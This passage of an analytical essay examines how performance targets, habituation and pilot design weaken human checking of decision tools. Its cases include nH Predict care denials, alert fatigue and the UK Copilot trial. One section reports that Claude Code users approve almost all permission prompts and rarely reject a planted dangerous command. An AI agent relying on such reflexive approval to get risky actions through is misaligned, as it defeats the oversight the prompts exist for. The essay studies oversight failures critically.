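Many older Americans who leave hospital after a stroke or a broken hip need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing facility. The company naviHealth manages this care for UnitedHealthcare and other Medicare Advantage insurers. Its tool, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million earlier patients in a database to predict how long the patient will stay and when they can leave. Optum, which like UnitedHealthcare is part of UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020.

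*Finalist*, a collection of Ross and Herman's (2023) articles for the health news site STAT, describes internal documents that set targets for naviHealth's case managers. These employees ran the nH Predict tool, gathered medical records and chose whether to press for more care or recommend a denial. In 2022, their patients' stays had to be within 3% of the days that the tool projected. In 2023, the company tightened this to under 1%.

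The target covered a case manager's patients as a group. If the tool allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay no more than 101. If one patient stayed six extra days, the other nine had to leave a combined five days early.

A case manager could miss this target through bad luck alone. In an invented example, the tool predicts a ten-day stay for each of 300 patients a year. It is right on average, but the number of days patients need varies independently, with a standard deviation of five days. The standard deviation of the total is 5 × √300, or about 87 days. A 3% target allows 90 days over the predicted total of 3,000, and a 1% target allows 30. If every patient stays exactly as long as necessary, the case manager will miss the 3% target in about 15% of years and the 1% target in about 36%.

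The 2023 target also included "short stays", such as when a patient soon returned to hospital. If these counted like any other stay, the case manager's figures would have improved when a patient got worse and went back to hospital on the fourth day.

Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. Another case manager, who had 27 patients and as many as 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to process them all correctly. A training document suggested answering nurses who thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave by asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" But a prediction based on similar patients' stays is roughly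 an average, so many patients will need to stay longer than predicted.

Several former employees thought the tool was useful for understanding what care a patient was likely to need, but they objected to managers treating its estimate as a deadline. There was also a real problem for the company to solve, since nursing homes had long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary, and many patients would rather recover at home. A target for shorter stays could help these patients, but it gives staff no reason to notice when a patient isn't ready to leave.

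UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or encourage employees to do so. According to the company, medical directors make all denials using Medicare's criteria, and the 1% target is one of several performance measures. If staff missed it, supervisors would look into why. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a spokesperson called the predictions "estimates only".

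Even if a doctor makes every denial, the target can influence the result, because a case manager who expects trouble over extra days may not ask for them. The documents are strong evidence that the target existed, and the company accepts this in its reply. The evidence that it was enforced is weaker, because it comes from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous. Ross and Herman don't compare patients' stays before and after the target, so its effect on care is unknown.

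### Denials and appeals

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff obtained figures on how often the three insurers refused admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide much of this rehabilitation.

| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

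UnitedHealthcare's denial rate grew ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth handled these requests for it. This is weak evidence about nH Predict because the rate had already tripled by 2020, before UnitedHealthcare announced the move to naviHealth in March 2021. Humana's denial rate was also lower in 2022 than in 2019, although it had used naviHealth since 2017.

The figures also cover admissions, whereas the 1% target concerned how long patients stayed once admitted. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make admission decisions, but one current and one former naviHealth employee told Ross and Herman that the company had used nH Predict to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. The subcommittee based its claim that managers pressed reviewers to follow the algorithm on media reports, mainly STAT's, so the claim doesn't independently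 confirm those reports.

In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about newer figures from federal inspectors. The company had refused 12.9% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, slightly more than in 2022. It reversed 99.7% of the refusals that patients or providers appealed.

That suggests the original decisions were a poor guide to what the insurer would decide on a second look, at least in the cases that people contested. It doesn't show that 99.7% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and an appeal may include records that the first reviewer never saw.

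The "90% error rate" that critics often attribute to nH Predict comes from a similar calculation. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces it to a lawsuit alleging that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 20 of every 10,000 patients with a denial would appeal and 18 would win. Those results don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

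Managers can't tell from a low number of appeals whether decisions are good, because patients may have given up. Lynch said that naviHealth tracked appeals against each case manager and that her supervisor told her she had too many. A case manager can reduce appeals by making better decisions or by discouraging patients from appealing. The company told STAT that it asked patients about their appeals to understand unresolved problems and improve its service, not to intimidate them.

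Winning an appeal might bring only a few more days of care. One former case manager said that a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, and that another denial nearly always followed. NaviHealth said repeat denials could have several causes. For example, a patient's return home might have been delayed by a wheelchair ramp that had since been finished.

In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed, with the stated aim of making the correct decision early. The subcommittee suspected that the company might focus on denials that people were likely to challenge rather than on wrongful denials in general. An insurer that did this could reduce the number of successful appeals while still refusing care to patients who were just as ill but less likely to appeal.

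### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The lawsuit Potter describes is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which families filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken, who was 91, had fractured his leg and ankle. According to Potter's account of the complaint, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined he no longer needed it. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

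In February 2025 the judge allowed some of the claims to go ahead, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that on 9 March 2026 the court ordered the insurer to hand over a wide range of documents on its use of AI in claims. Law360 reports that these include records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment. The documents could provide much better evidence than the accounts of a few former employees.

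In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for asking to sue on behalf of a whole class of patients. In August, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) sought permission to add a "filed-rate" defence to the company's formal answer. This defence generally prevents courts from second-guessing rates that a regulator has approved. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objects that the deadline for amendments had passed more than a year earlier. The families' central claims about the algorithm remained allegations while the two sides argued over which defences the court should consider.

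### Time saved

Organisations often report all the time a tool saves as free capacity, although the figure combines time staff used to spend looking for documents with time they used to spend thinking about the case. In April 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee heard that software which pointed reviewers to evidence in a patient's file had cut six to ten minutes from each review. This was a real gain if the software only replaced searching, but if reviewers stopped reading the rest of the file, some of the saving came from less checking.

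At the same meeting, the committee discussed a different tool, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a person. In testing, it sped up handling and raised the denial rate. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That may be correct, but the figures would be the same if the tool had led reviewers to overlook evidence in a patient's favour. Clinicians could help settle this by reviewing a sample of the decisions without seeing the tool's recommendations.

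A department can also save time by creating work for someone else. Suppose a tool saves the claims department eight minutes on each of 100 claims but leads to six more wrongful denials, which each take the appeals office 150 minutes to correct. The claims department reports saving 800 minutes, but the appeals office spends an extra 900, so the organisation loses 100 minutes overall.

Staff may also have to work harder to save time. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) describes research in which clinicians spent less time on each note but felt more mentally tired because they had to keep interacting with the system and monitoring it. In the radiotherapy study, planning became 15% faster while at least one specialist tried fewer alternative plans.

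### Adoption

The adoption rate is the share of staff who use the tool, or the share of cases in which they use it. It helps show whether the tool has become part of ordinary work, but it is a poor measure of what people do with the output. Making a tool run automatically, as Penda Health did with AI Consult, can raise adoption to nearly 100% without changing anyone's opinion of the tool.

An adoption target also hides useful information. If a nurse stops opening a tool because it works badly for the patients on one ward, low use is a warning that managers should investigate. Once the nurse has to open it for every patient, managers lose that warning. The nurse may open it only after making a decision, which does little harm but makes the adoption figure meaningless.

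In one training document, NaviHealth told case managers to discuss the algorithm's predictions twice with patients and with the clinicians looking after them. Staff had to log each conversation, and managers audited the logs. Managers could use the logs to check whether case managers had passed on the predicted discharge date, but not whether the date suited the patient.

Modi argues that when hospitals don't measure the burden on staff, their reviews of AI tools tend to focus on accuracy, adoption and use. Clinicians' exhaustion then looks like a personal failure to cope. A hospital could see full adoption as a success even if staff find the tool exhausting and use it because they have no choice.

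### Agreement and overrides

Very different reviewers can agree with the tool equally often, so the agreement rate is not a reliable measure of trust or quality. Suppose each case has two possible decisions, and the tool recommends the wrong one in 10 of 100 cases.

| Reviewer | Agreement with the tool | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 10 |
| Corrects every error | 90% | 0 |
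| Overrides 10 cases at random | 90% | 18 on average |

On average, the random reviewer corrects one of the tool's errors and turns nine correct recommendations into wrong decisions. Someone who sees only the agreement rate can't tell this reviewer from the perfect one.

If managers set a target of 95% agreement, even the perfect reviewer must approve at least five recommendations they know are wrong, so the target rewards over-reliance. Managers who worry about rubber-stamping might instead require staff to override at least 15% of recommendations, but the perfect reviewer would then have to reject five correct ones. An override target of exactly 10% matches the tool's true error rate, but a reviewer can meet it by choosing cases at random. The true error rate will also change as the tool and the cases change.

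NaviHealth's length-of-stay target was a form of agreement target, although it let case managers balance one patient's longer stay against another's shorter one. Agreement can also become a target without anyone describing it as one. In January 2022 a senior employee at CVS included the rate at which staff referred requests for advance approval to doctors in a list of the year's goals. The employee's boss replied by email. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interpreted the reply as linking success in avoiding unnecessary referrals to how often doctors denied the requests they received. On that reading, a doctor who approved a request would make the referral look unnecessary. The subcommittee warned that this could add to the pressure on doctors to deny care.

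According to Modi, some hospitals track override rates, and some clinicians feel they have to explain themselves more when they ignore AI guidance than when they follow it. Similarly, the Home Office's immigration tool reportedly required officials to give an explanation only when they rejected its recommendations. If such a system also had an agreement target, staff who disagreed with it would face both extra paperwork and a worse performance figure.

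### Using several measures together

Adding targets helps only if the new ones cover what the old ones leave out. An insurer that tracks length of stay could also track how many patients return to hospital within 30 days and whether patients can manage at home. A case manager who sent patients home too early would then do well on the first measure and badly on the others. But if the penalty for long stays is much larger than the penalty for readmissions, staff still have good reason to concentrate on length of stay.

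Modi recommends that hospitals monitor alert burden, fatigue and patients' experience alongside performance, and make appropriate overrides a normal part of the work. The article doesn't test these proposals.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another, with stronger incentives for the first. The benefits office could give one team a daily target for routine cases and pay another a fixed wage to check a sample of those decisions, with no target for volume. If managers began to judge the checking team by how many errors it found, its members would have a reason to report trivial ones.

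The Penda trial is a useful example of checking one measure against another, because its results on treatment failure tempered those on clinical notes. But the researchers used these measures to evaluate the tool, and the figures might have become less reliable if officers' pay or jobs had depended on them.

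## How repeated use weakens checking

Repetition can weaken checking even when staff have no target to meet, and habituation is one possible cause. *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, cites Rankin and colleagues' 2009 definition of habituation as "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation". The definition excludes declines caused by tired muscles or dulled senses. In decision support, the response that declines is reading the output and considering whether it is right.

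*Learning in Plants*, a paper on the mimosa plant, lists some regular patterns in habituation. The response to a repeated stimulus fades faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent. It drops steeply at first and then levels off. The response to similar stimuli also weakens. The response returns after a long break or after a strong, unfamiliar stimulus. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* adds that the recovery may be only partial, and that some of the decline can last for days or weeks.

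In an invented example, a reviewer who has seen *n* prompts catches this share of the errors:

20% + 60% × e^(−*n*/50)

The reviewer catches 80% of errors at the start, 42% after 50 prompts, 28% after 100 and 21% after 200. After a two-week holiday, the rate might recover to 60%, but it would probably fall faster the second time. Researchers who started measuring at the 200th prompt would find almost no further decline and might conclude that the reviewer had not habituated, even though the reviewer was already missing nearly four in five errors.

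### Other reasons for checking less

Tiredness also makes people check less. A nurse at the end of a 12-hour shift may respond poorly to every alert, including kinds the nurse has never seen before, and should do better after a night's sleep.

A reviewer may also have learned that the system is usually right. A claims handler who has checked 300 recommendations and found two errors has good evidence about the tool, and it may be sensible to check less. But the handler may keep trusting the tool after that evidence no longer applies, for example when the insurer installs a new version or starts selling a different kind of policy.

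Finally, a reviewer may decide that checking isn't worth the time, as in the checking-cost model. Unlike trust, this can lead a busy reviewer to skip checks on a tool they know is often wrong.

| Cause | Grows with | After a week away from the tool | What else should restore checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Number of similar prompts seen | Checking partly recovers | A prompt that looks or sounds different |
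| Tiredness | Hours worked without rest | Checking recovers | Sleep or lighter work |
| Learned trust | Number of correct recommendations seen | Little change | Seeing the tool make errors |
| Reasoned choice | Cost of a check | Little change | Quicker checks, or a higher personal cost for missed errors |

To isolate habituation, researchers would have to vary the number of prompts while keeping the tool's accuracy, the working hours and the effort needed to check each recommendation the same. In ordinary work, these all change together. By the five-hundredth prompt, a reviewer has usually worked longer, seen more correct recommendations and built up a backlog.

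Habituated people can err in two opposite directions, depending on which response lets them get on with their work. They approve permission prompts without reading them because approving is the quick way to continue, which leads to over-reliance. When an alert interrupts a prescription, dismissing it is quicker, so they ignore the warning, which leads to disuse. A doctor could easily have both habits, signing drafted letters and closing drug alerts without reading either.

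### Permission prompts in Claude Code

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code, its programming agent, would by default stop asking users to approve each action on several subscription plans. An automated checker would review the actions instead. To support the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

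Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. The contrast does suggest that the same users can be critical when judging something else, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The approval rates alone therefore can't show whether users were reading the prompts.

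A better test is to show people a prompt that they ought to reject. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

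The sample is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to have moved the 13.6% figure by more than about two percentage points. It's harder to say how well the figure applies to real work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have cared less than a developer would about a real project. They also knew the project less well, which made it harder to notice an out-of-place command. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because the new default lets its agent work longer without interruption.

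The fall from 17% to 5% fits habituation, but other explanations are possible. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised how many ordinary prompts came first. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Testers who reached 50 prompts had probably also worked longer and seen more harmless commands, so tiredness and learned trust could have contributed. The dangerous commands shown later were probably no harder to recognise, since the automated checker blocked them at about the same rate however long the session had lasted. Including a group that took a break after 50 prompts would have helped to separate these explanations.

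Many users had chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 62% had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. About 48% had written a rule that let practically any command run without a prompt. Writing such a rule is a deliberate choice, unlike clicking through a prompt without reading it. The use of such rules also fits the February usage data, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often. Repeated prompts may have made these users impatient, but the users may also have judged, rightly or wrongly, that the prompts were not worth their time.

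### What gets through

Suppose 1 permission prompt in 500 is dangerous, so 10,000 prompts contain 20 dangerous ones. At the early catch rate of 17%, people stop about 3 of them on average and miss about 17. At the late rate of 5%, they stop 1 and miss 19.

Preventing the decline entirely would therefore stop only two or three more of the 20 dangerous commands. Testers miss most of them even when they have just started. If testers had started by catching 90% and then declined by the same 12 points, the number they missed would have risen from 2 to 4.4. An organisation in that position should worry mainly about the decline. If reviewers catch only 17% on the first day, the low starting rate is the larger problem, and breaks and redesigned prompts may do little to solve it if they only restore reviewers to that rate.

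Counting rejections wouldn't reveal either problem. If users reject 3% of the 10,000 prompts, they make 300 rejections, 15 times the number of dangerous commands. At the testers' overall catch rate, fewer than three of those 300 would stop a dangerous command.

### Alerts in older, rule-based systems

Hospitals had trouble with repeated prompts long before they had language models. Their record systems used fixed rules to warn about drug interactions or remind doctors of overdue tests, and clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts, according to a review that Ancker's team cites. People in health care usually blame *alert fatigue*, but the term covers at least two explanations. Clinicians may get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or they may respond less to an alert because they have seen it before.

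Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested these ideas against each other in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, for example about vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

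With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference. This is some evidence against overwork as the explanation, although a yearly total is a crude measure of how tired a clinician is at a particular moment.

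Dismissing a repeated reminder can be reasonable, since a doctor who has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test has little to gain from reading the same reminder a month later. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats for the same patient when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be *probability matching*, or responding to a signal about as often as it has proved worth responding to. If so, they have learned to distrust the alerts, which is the opposite of learning to trust a recommendation.

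Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders to test the effect of repeated exposure over time. If clinicians were growing used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in people over 65, showed this pattern, and acceptance probably fell because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend. The researchers concluded that the data did not support desensitisation.

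This is good evidence that clinicians did not gradually tire of each new reminder, but it doesn't rule out habituation to reminders in general. The median clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and the health centres had used the same record system since 2003. Since habituation spreads to similar stimuli, clinicians may have responded weakly to a new reminder from its first day. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy exposure could have hidden an effect. They also cite an earlier study by Embi and Leonard, in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

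Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, studied a single alert at UCLA Health in Los Angeles, which appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. The alert stayed at the side of the screen without interrupting the physician, who could respond by adding a diagnosis, opening guidance or recording what had been done. The data covered 55,649 visits with 418 physicians. For each visit, the researchers counted how many alerts of any kind, except drug alerts, the physician had seen in the previous 90 days.

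| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Adjusted response to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

The *odds ratio* between the last group and the first was 0.38. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% response rate means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and a 39% rate means odds of about 0.64. Dividing 0.25 by 0.64 gives roughly 0.38, allowing for rounding. Other alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect, with an odds ratio of 0.78 for three or more compared with none.

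The timing also suggests that exposure mattered. Physicians responded to 50% to 60% of the depression alerts each month until June 2019, when the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then fell gradually over several months. The decline began before the hospital upgraded its record system and before the pandemic. The odds ratios barely changed when Murad and colleagues used a model that allowed for lasting differences between physicians, so the result isn't just due to some doctors being less responsive than others.

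However, physicians who see more patients also see more alerts, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of visits, so part of the effect could come from busy periods. The pattern does not fully fit habituation either, because the response rose slightly between the first two groups, where it should have fallen fastest. Murad and colleagues interpret the rise as an initial sensitising effect. Doctors can also treat depression without clicking the alert, so a patient may have been treated even when no click was recorded.

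In a more recent study of Kenyan clinics that used AI Consult, Korom and colleagues tracked both the flags that appeared at the start of a visit and how often officers finished a visit with a red flag unresolved. The officers who left red flags unresolved most often started doing so more again towards the end of the study. They may have become habituated to the flags, but the researchers suspect that they were generally disengaged. General disengagement should also have harmed their other work, whereas habituation should mostly have affected how they responded to the flags.

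### An emergency department tool that doctors stopped opening

People can also lose interest in a tool that never interrupts them. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a pilot of SHAKED, which combines several language models, in a large hospital's emergency department. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that the pilot covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Although expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study period.

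Use also fell within each shift. Each additional hour on duty cut the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight. The doctor would use the tool least at the end of a long shift, when help might be most valuable.

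Yesil blames fatigue, which could plausibly explain the decline within shifts, although a growing queue of patients could have the same effect. Fatigue explains the decline over four weeks less well. Doctors can rest between shifts, so unless their rota became harder, fatigue should have produced much the same pattern within a shift in the last week as in the first.

The longer decline could reflect habituation or the loss of novelty, but the doctors may also have concluded that the tool wasn't much use to them, since even an appropriate answer doesn't help a doctor who already knows it. The odds that they would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing where it helped. Patients stayed for an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so doctors who hoped the tool would clear the department faster had little reason to continue.

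### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

When a tool gets worse, reviewers need to notice and start checking more. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) describes a randomised experiment on this, whose results Neely (2026) summarises in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

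The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% in the last block, where every AI answer was wrong. Each correct answer there required rejecting the AI's, so the physicians did so in at least 58% of cases and were far from following it blindly. But only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, rising to 18 (37.5%) when the researchers asked directly.

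One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a common proposal for reducing over-reliance because it makes people think for themselves. It did not improve their performance. In the final block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, some of that gap may be chance. Neely doesn't say how many in the answer-first group switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, so the extent of over-reliance is unclear.

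The experiment can't show that habit caused the failure. The AI became less reliable as the physicians gained experience with it, so the effects of repetition can't be separated from those of worse advice. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which may have made the task harder. Separating these effects would require a comparison group whose AI stayed 90% reliable throughout, and Neely mentions none. If physicians in that group had caught fewer of the AI's errors over time, that would have suggested habituation or growing trust. Neely adds that 38% of the participants were still in training and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

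Habit may not be needed to explain why people accept an AI's mistakes, because trust can form quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. Ten correct suggestions seem too few to make anyone less attentive, but they may be enough to make unfamiliar software look reliable. Or the radiologists may have trusted it from the first case.

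People who trust a system for good reasons should become more careful once it starts making obvious mistakes. Many physicians in the heart-sound experiment did not notice that the AI had started making such mistakes, even when half or more of its answers were wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) likewise found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. A doctor who believes a wrong suggestion has no reason to count it as an error, so the doctor's trust can remain intact.

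### Four weeks with partial driving automation

Researchers can watch attention more directly in cars than they usually can in an office or clinic. Partial driving automation steers, keeps to a set speed and holds a distance from the car in front, while the driver must watch the road and take over when needed. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) filmed ten volunteers who drove a Volvo with such a system for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The volunteers chose when to use the system. The researchers counted them as disengaged when they handled a phone or other electronics, or took both hands off the wheel.

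After a month, drivers using partial automation were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the beginning, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. When they used only the part of the system that controls speed and distance, they were no more disengaged than in manual driving. The change therefore probably did not come only from drivers relaxing in an unfamiliar car full of cameras.

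In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) compared the attention of 29 drivers, in three groups, between the first two weeks and the last two. Two groups grew less attentive in the second half. The third was already highly distracted when using the system in the first half and stayed that way. As with the permission prompts, watching only for a decline would have missed the people whose attention was poor from the start.

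The third group's drivers differed from the others in several ways that might explain this. Their training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the other two groups' training stressed its limits. They also drove after Volvo had changed how the steering worked and made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. They joined the study later and had a different requirement for how much they drove. With nine or ten people in each group and no random assignment, the study can't show which of these differences mattered.

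Driving is only loosely comparable to decision support, because a driver has to watch continuously, whereas a claims handler receives individual cases and can stop to think about each. The driving trials also don't separate habituation from learned trust, since drivers who see a car hold its lane for hundreds of miles learn that it usually can. Repeating the trial after a few weeks without the system could help distinguish the two. Habituation should partly fade over the break, but drivers would probably still remember how well the car steered.

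## Why pilots misjudge full use, and trial designs that correct for it

Most organisations decide on rollout after a pilot of a few weeks or months, which may be too short for users to start checking the tool's output less carefully. Pilots also differ from ordinary use in other ways, some of which make the tool look better than it will be and some worse.

Volunteers usually make a tool look better in a pilot than it will in full use. Suppose keen staff save 40 minutes a day with it and everyone else saves 10. If keen staff make up 70% of the pilot but only 20% of the workforce, the average saving will fall from 31 minutes in the pilot to 16 after rollout.

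Pilots also tend to come with training, a project team that answers questions quickly and managers who ask how things are going. People who know they are being studied may check their work more carefully than usual. But staff also need time to learn a tool, and may not bother if they expect to lose it in three months. Many will also keep using their old method until they trust the new one, so they do some of the work twice.

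People's first reactions can make a change look better or worse than it is. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an experiment in which Microsoft changed a mail button on its site msn.com. People clicked the button often at first, apparently because it no longer did what they expected, and stopped once they learned it had changed. Early click counts would have made the change look popular. Microsoft ended the experiment early to avoid annoying people. A *primacy effect* is the reverse, in which old habits make a good change look poor until people adjust.

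A short trial can even show an effect in the wrong direction. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more at first, which looks like success, but later stop using the engine.

For safety, many organisations start with easy cases. An insurer might pilot a tool on small, simple claims. Staff rarely get these wrong, so the tool has little to add. The tool will also make few mistakes on them. If it errs in 1% of claims, a pilot of 500 contains about five errors, too few to show how well staff catch them.

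The tool may also change during the pilot. If an update cuts its error rate from 10% to 3%, the pilot's average covers both versions, but the organisation will roll out only the later one. Staff who learned to be careful with the first version may also check the second more closely than people who never saw the tool fail so often. Because these biases distort the pilot's results in different directions, an organisation can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed percentage.

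### How a pilot changes its users

People can also form habits during a pilot that work only under pilot conditions. In a hypothetical claims office, a project team checks the tool's recommendations each morning and removes the obvious mistakes. Over three months, a handler sees 1,500 recommendations, of which five are wrong. The handler learns to approve quickly, which does little harm while the team is catching the errors. After rollout, the team no longer checks the recommendations, but the handler still approves them quickly and may by then be training colleagues to do the same.

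Managers may meanwhile reorganise the work around the tool. Say the office had ten handlers who each decided 40 claims a day. With the tool, eight handlers can decide 50 each, so managers move the other two elsewhere. If the office then switches the tool off to measure its effect, the eight handlers will return to their old pace and decide 320 claims a day, leaving 80 undone. The backlog will make the tool look indispensable, even though ten handlers could decide all 400 claims without it.

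By the time an organisation decides on rollout, it may have no *unaided comparison*, a record of how comparable people do the same work without the tool. Often nobody measured the work beforehand, and everyone in the pilot has since adapted to the tool. Their estimates of how they would have done without it are a poor substitute.

Measuring only the people who still use the tool makes this worse. If half the staff save 20 minutes a day and the other half lose 10, the average saving is 5 minutes. Once the people who lose time stop using the tool, the average among the remaining users is 20 minutes. Because of this *survivorship bias*, the average can rise throughout a pilot without anyone getting better at using the tool.

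### Twenty-six minutes a day

The UK government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot show many of these problems. Copilot is a general assistant that drafts documents, summarises meetings and answers questions inside Microsoft's office software. It is not a decision-support system in the usual sense, and the 2024 version tested is out of date, so the trials are mainly useful as evidence about pilots.

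The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on 20,000 government employees in 12 organisations who had Copilot licences from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Its main finding was that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days over a working year. In a statement to the UK Parliament (2025), a minister said the experiment had used a "robust methodology".

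The 26-minute figure came from a survey towards the end of the trial. Participants estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the results. Nobody timed the work or compared it with that of people without a licence.

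Just over a third of the licence holders responded, 7,115 in all. If everyone else had saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 would have been about 9 minutes. That is an extreme assumption, but respondents seem to have been keener than average. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders in the usage data had not used it in the previous 30 days.

At the Department for Business and Trade, licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. To save the headline figure of 26 minutes a day, they would have had to save about 23 minutes per action, which is possible for drafting a report but seems high for an email. This is a rough check and doesn't refute the headline figure, because staff in other departments may have used Copilot more.

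The trial could also have underestimated the benefit. Some departments did not hand out all their licences until the end of the first month, and the festive period disrupted the last month. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that some people may have hesitated to commit to a tool they were going to lose. Users also suggested that they could save more time as they grew familiar with it. However, getting people to use Copilot took substantial effort, which a department might not keep up after rollout.

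Microsoft added features during the trial, including agents that connect to an organisation's own data. The Government Digital Service left these out of its analysis. It says the trial's limitations did not change the overall positive findings, but it could not measure the effect of those limitations without a comparison group. It also could not identify how people spent the time they saved.

In the survey, 82% of users said they would not want to return to working without Copilot. This is good evidence that they liked it but weaker evidence that they worked better with it, because people may also dislike giving up a tool they have rearranged their work around.

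### What one department found

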